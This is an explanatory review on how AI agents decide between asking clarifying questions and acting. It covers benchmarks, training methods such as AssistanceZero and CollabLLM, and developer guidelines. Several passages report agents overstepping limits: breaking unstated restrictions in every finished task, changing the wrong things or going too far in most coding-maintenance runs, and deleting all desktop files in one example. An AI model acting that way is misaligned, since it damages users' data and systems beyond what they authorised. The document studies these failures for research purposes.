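On MCP-Atlas, Claude got the same gain as GPT-5.2 with far fewer questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude seldom asked, it gained nothing and GPT-5.2 gained a lot. How often a model asks also depends heavily on the set-up. Claude asked in 79% of attempts on TheAgentCompany in this study, but in 23% of Gulati and colleagues' sessions on the same benchmark.

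Agents respond to what they are told about the user. Pu, Lee and colleagues told Claude either that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, Claude asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The 142 extra questions therefore added 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the 124 it asked the executive. Claude seems to have dropped mainly its less useful questions, as an agent should if it weighs the value of information against the greater burden of interrupting a busy user.

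### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent can't ask about a gap in its instructions that it hasn't noticed. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 coding and database tasks in which most of the gaps show up only once the agent starts to look around. A user might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without saying how short a stop has to be. Each task has three to five gaps, and the agent has to resolve all of them to succeed.

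Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 when it could read the task and ask questions but could not open the database. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. Asking everything first can therefore miss gaps that exploring would reveal, though the test covered only one model and only the database tasks.

They score questions by precision, the share that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves by asking. These combine into a single score,

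Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The score penalizes both asking nothing and asking too many questions. But it weights all gaps equally and all wasted questions equally, so it doesn't measure the value of information.

When every gap was filled in advance, the four models in the April 2026 paper solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the coding tasks. When they had to ask, they solved 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the coding tasks. Part of this drop occurs because a model must find every gap to solve a task. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts and has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which found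 61% of the gaps, solved 39% of the database tasks in three attempts.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%, compared with 4% for GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from the original paper. The scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The leading score is about what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in the paper when it was given every answer in advance.

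Some of the rise may not come from better judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in the ranking but solved 24% of all tasks in the paper, so the testing has probably changed. A ranking by tasks solved also doesn't show how many needless questions the agents asked.

### Agents that don't stop to ask

In HiL-Bench, agents are told that a knowledgeable person is available. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often agents asked when nobody was going to reply. It ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks with some information vague or missing. Each model was run in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. On average, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three.

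Missing rules were the hardest omission for agents to notice. Agents with full instructions succeeded 76.5% of the time. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain private data, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but they rarely asked about the restriction and broke it in every task they finished. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would have raised success from 0% to 3.2%. For missing goals, they estimate a rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. Agents can keep working when they lack a rule but tend to get stuck when they lack a goal.

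Higher stakes don't reliably make agents more careful either. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of a project, and varied how clearly the instructions named the action, the target and the setting. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than they should have in 55.8–67.8% of runs. They were nearly as ready to act when the wording placed the job on a shared system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. Under the value-of-information formula, a question is worth most in that situation.

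In half a million everyday sessions, the coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). When users interrupted it, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. These messages are similar to the ones Gulati and colleagues sent. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

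### Work that can come before the question

The MCP-Atlas results give a rough size for d. If a successful task is worth 10, an agent that learns its goal at 30% of the run instead of 10% loses 2.8 on average, and one that learns an input that late loses 1.0. When a question subtracts 1, like Alice's at home, waiting to see if it becomes unnecessary can save at most 1, so an agent that is working on a guess shouldn't put off a question about its goal. Gulati and colleagues advise checking goals within the first few actions and asking about inputs in the first half of the run.

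But their agents didn't know that an answer was coming, so they had no reason to choose work that would be useful whatever the answer was, as the robot does when it makes the crust. The curves therefore show what an agent loses by guessing and getting the answer later. An agent that deliberately did such work first could lose much less, or nothing. On TheAgentCompany, the first steps were things like opening a browser and finding the right page, so none were wasted. Deferral helps only while there is such work left to do.

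For a coding or database agent, much of that work is reading, which changes nothing and reveals the gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 missed when it couldn't look. The agent can read the files first, ask about whatever is still unclear, and only then write or delete. Huang and colleagues likewise recommend asking before any action that depends on the missing information.

This order works less well for unstated rules, because reading may not reveal them and the agent doesn't see a choice to ask about. For example, if Alice can't eat wheat, she can say so when she instructs the robot, or the robot can ask before opening the flour whether it should avoid anything.

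## How are assistants built or trained to choose between asking and acting?

REVOIR calculates the value of a question every time it could ask one, which takes a lot of computation. A developer can instead train an assistant in advance to ask, act or wait at roughly the right moments, or have a separate part of the system decide.

### Planning inside an assistance game

The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built comes closest to solving an assistance game as the theory describes it. The player sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the player does with them. The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The player and the assistant share a reward of 1 for every correct change and −1 for every wrong one.

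If a block has probability p of being right, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while doing nothing earns 0. Taken alone, the block is worth placing only if the assistant is more than 50% sure it is right.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Even after they adjusted the rewards to encourage building, it built only 7% of the house. Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go, and works as follows:

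1. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and predicts which type of block belongs at each location. This prediction is the assistant's belief about the goal.
2. The same network predicts what the player will do next.
3. A tree search uses both predictions to simulate many sequences of moves and estimate the reward from each. The assistant picks an action that does well in the search.
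4. After each batch of play, training brings the predictions closer to the real goals and the player's real moves. It also brings the network's own first choice of action closer to the search's choice.

With a simulated player, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. After training, it did just as well without the search, so the network had learned to choose good actions directly.

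The method needs a realistic simulated player. To make one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, trained a model to imitate them and combined that model with planning. Simulated players that only maximized reward built much faster than people do and predicted people's moves poorly.

In a study, 16 people each built the same house alone and with three different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced human player. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

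This assistant cannot ask questions in words, so it learns by watching the player and from the player's corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It can also start with work that requires little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out a foundation after the player has outlined it.

To add spoken questions, a developer would need a model of how people answer them. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as moves in the game. One language model would simulate the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task.

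### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

Developers usually train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare several replies to the same conversation, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The raters normally judge only the next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models tend to guess what a person wants instead of asking. A rater may prefer a complete answer based on an assumption to a clarifying question, which doesn't yet answer anything.

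Suppose people rate each of the robot's possible responses to a request for a pie. An apple pie scores 6 on average, while the question "apple or cherry?" scores 0 because it leaves everyone without a pie. If the raters could answer the question and then rate the pie they got, asking would score 9. Training on ratings of single responses therefore teaches the robot to guess, even if every rater is honest and careful.

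Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give an example from programming. A user leaves out several details when asking for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user never requested. Another asks about the missing details first. When a language model scored each reply for helpfulness, the code scored higher. When the score also included simulated later turns, the question scored much better.

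### Rewarding what a question leads to

An early approach was to train a model on examples of good behaviour. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022), in *Assistance with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer clear questions directly, ask about vague ones and then use the reply. The model answered more accurately than a version that couldn't ask. But this kind of training requires someone to decide beforehand which requests are vague.

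Zhang, Knox and Choi let the outcome decide. For a question with k possible meanings, they simulate k users, who each have one meaning in mind. Each user replies to the assistant's clarifying question, and the assistant then gives a final answer. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the right answer:

score = (1/k) × Σᵢ [1 if user i gets the right answer, otherwise 0].

A direct answer is scored the same way and is preferred if the scores tie. Training then makes the higher-scoring response more likely. The table shows how well three small models' final answers matched what users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

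| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, then trained on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, then trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on later answers produced better questions than training on single-reply ratings. But the models in the middle three rows always ask, so this comparison doesn't test whether single-reply ratings make a model ask less often.

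Choosing when to ask was harder. The models in the last row asked 56–61% of the time and lost much of the benefit of asking. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human judgments about ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was somewhat better at recognizing clear questions that it could answer correctly.

Apart from the tie rule, this score doesn't penalise asking. If the robot is 95% sure that Alice wants apple, it does better to guess, but training would favour asking, because a question would satisfy every simulated user and a guess only 95% of them.

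Wu and colleagues include such a penalty. They score a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and averaging

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement,

where length is the amount of text and λ sets how heavily it counts. A language model scores engagement from 0 to 1. To save computation, the simulation covers only the next few turns, and looking two turns ahead gave a good balance.

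A score that covers several turns also gives credit for corrections. If the simulated user notices every mistake and corrections take little effort, this training could teach the robot to guess, even though guessing would be the wrong choice if Alice notices fewer mistakes than the simulated user.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way. In simulated conversations, its success rate rose from 9.3% to 13.0% on coding problems and from 11.0% to 16.5% on difficult mathematics. Telling the original model to ask questions raised these rates to 11.0% and 12.5%.

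They also tested the version trained on coding on a different task, which was answering questions about a passage of text. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification.

| Model | When the question was ambiguous | When it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 53% | 28% |

The assistant still asked questions on the new task, but many of them were unnecessary. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer matters compared with an interruption.

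Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and finished 10.4% sooner. People who used the version that was only told to ask took about 6% longer than those who used the original, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Participants had to exchange at least eight messages with their assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to questions about a quick request.

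### Learning from a teacher that knows the answer

Patel and colleagues trained Reflection-DPO, the fine-tuned policy in the earlier household test, using two copies of a language model. They gave the user's preferences to one copy, the teacher, and had the other, the student, attempt the task without them. Wherever the two chose different actions, the researchers used the difference to create training examples.

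The student can't simply copy the teacher. If the teacher adds cherry because it knows what Alice wants, a student that copies this learns to add cherry without knowing why. Patel and colleagues therefore add a step they call reflection:

1. The student sees its own action and the teacher's, and writes a question that might have helped it predict the teacher's choice.
2. The method calculates how much the question would have helped, as P(teacher's action | question) − P(teacher's action). Both probabilities come from the student.
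3. If the gain is large enough, the question becomes the preferred response for that moment. If it isn't, the teacher's action becomes the preferred response, unless the student considers that action very unlikely. In that case, the method skips the example.
4. Training makes the preferred response more likely and the student's original action less likely.

If the student already finds the teacher's action more likely than its own, the method uses that action without considering a question.

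Without reflection, the student asked only around one question per task and satisfied 17.5% of familiar users' preferences, compared with 27.5% for an untrained model that never asked and 44.1% for the full method. Copying a well-informed teacher therefore harmed performance when the student had no way to get the same information.

The trained student asked more questions when more of the user's preferences applied to the task, while the other methods asked roughly the same number regardless. But the training doesn't penalize questions, and the student asked nearly ten per task, although only five or six preferences usually applied.

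### Paying an agent to ask

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, found that rewarding an assistant only for the result was not enough in practice, although in theory it needs no separate reward for asking because a useful question leads to a better result. Their simulated household robot must fetch a particular object, such as one of several cups, after a vague request. It can look around and ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, size or location.

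They trained a small model by reinforcement learning, with this reward at each step:

r = r₁ × (task completed) + r₂ × (subgoal reached) + r₃ × (useful question) − r₄ × (question over budget) − r₅.

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and r₅ is a small penalty for every step. During training, another language model is given the object the user wants and determines which questions would help identify it. If four cups of different colours are on the same table, "Is it the red cup?" is a useful question, while "Is it on the table?" would not rule out any of them.

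The table gives success rates first in new homes, then on new requests that needed more questions than any in training. The last column is the number of questions asked in new homes divided by the minimum needed.

| Method | New homes | Harder requests | Questions asked ÷ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with camera images, no training | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 |
| Trained to imitate successful examples | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
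| Reinforcement learning, reward for success only | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for subgoals | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |

When rewarded only for success, the robot learned nothing, probably because it almost never completed the whole task by chance. Adding a reward for useful questions fixed this. But the trained robot still asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed, even though it lost reward for exceeding its question budget. When Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed up to four extra questions without a penalty, the robot asked more and succeeded more often. A developer could set this budget according to how much users mind interruptions.

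In one successful run, the robot found all four cups before asking anything. Searching is useful whichever cup the user wants, and it helps the robot learn which questions are worth asking.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* also rewards questions directly when they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Such a reward would need a limit on what counts as the goal, or it could train an assistant to ask about things that don't matter to the task, such as Alice's plates.

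### Giving the decision to a separate part

A developer can also divide the work between agents without changing the model. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, built a coding system that separates detecting missing information from writing code. They tested it on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, with instructions that left out important details. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the divided system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The divided system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

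Developers mostly tune coding agents to finish tasks on their own, so a single agent may keep working even when its instructions are missing information. This reason for overlooking missing information doesn't apply to a component that doesn't write code.

*Curiosity by Design* (2025) divides the work more simply. One trained model judges whether a request is clear. If it isn't, a second trained model writes a question, and the assistant produces code only after the user replies. Because every question comes at the start, the system would miss gaps that appear only after an agent opens the files, like many of those in HiL-Bench.

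An assistant that notices missing information must still choose what to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that first collects a wide range of possible questions, then selects those whose answers could change how the program behaves, using a simplified version of the value of information. With a limit of five questions per task, the method was better overall at identifying necessary questions than Edwards and Schuster's system and two others, for all four models tested. *CONTRA* reports that Edwards and Schuster's system often missed questions it should have asked.

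### Does a trained model have to reason this way?

AssistanceZero has a part that predicts the user's goal, so a developer can inspect its predictions. A language model trained to ask good questions may have no such part. Training selects for behaviour that scores well in training, and different internal processes can produce that behaviour. One model might track several things the user could want, while another might have learned that certain phrases in a request usually call for a question. The two could behave identically throughout training and then differ on an unfamiliar task. Training a model in an assistance game therefore doesn't guarantee that it will reason as the theory prescribes.

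Developers can still use the theory as a standard for an assistant's behaviour. They can check whether it asks about the filling and not the plate, and whether it asks less when the user is busy. Pu, Lee and colleagues ran this kind of check in their test with the busy executive, without needing to know how Claude reached its decisions. AssistanceZero also shows that a network can act well without running the search that trained it. But developers can test only some situations, and good results in those don't settle how the assistant will behave in very different ones.

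### Written rules for asking

Developers also put their expectations in writing. OpenAI does this mainly in its Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists a rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The rule is a guideline, so context can override it.

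The version of 27 October 2025 applies the same idea to agents. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. Actions that depend on these assumptions correspond to reward-dependent choices.

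Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) also covers what Claude should do while waiting. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask a person a question, or to make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working productively in the meantime. It should be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This resembles making the crust while waiting for Alice, but stopping before any step that can't be undone.

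Neither company's rule sets a number for how sure the assistant should be before acting or how much weight to give an interruption. The model has to judge both from its training and the situation.

### Where products put the question

Products can also give users chances to step in. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) discusses two such features in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. In plan mode, the agent proposes a plan before it changes any code. Its approval modes control which actions need the user's permission.

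An agent can usefully present a plan after it has read the files but before it has committed to a guess. Like the robot's list of cooking methods, the plan lets the user correct a wrong assumption before the work starts, but only if the user notices it.

An assistant asks for approval later, just before it acts, to check that the user will allow the action. If the robot asks Alice before turning on the oven, it avoids taking a fire risk she hasn't accepted, but it still doesn't know which filling she wants. A coding agent can get permission for every command and still build the wrong program. To find out what the user wants, it also has to ask about the result.

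Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics*, a tool for analysing how agents handle missing information, treats the decision to consult a person as an ability of the whole system, including harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. Huang and colleagues' comparison of harnesses supports this view. The same model may therefore ask good questions in one product and guess in another, so a developer who moves a model to a new harness should retest how it decides when to ask.
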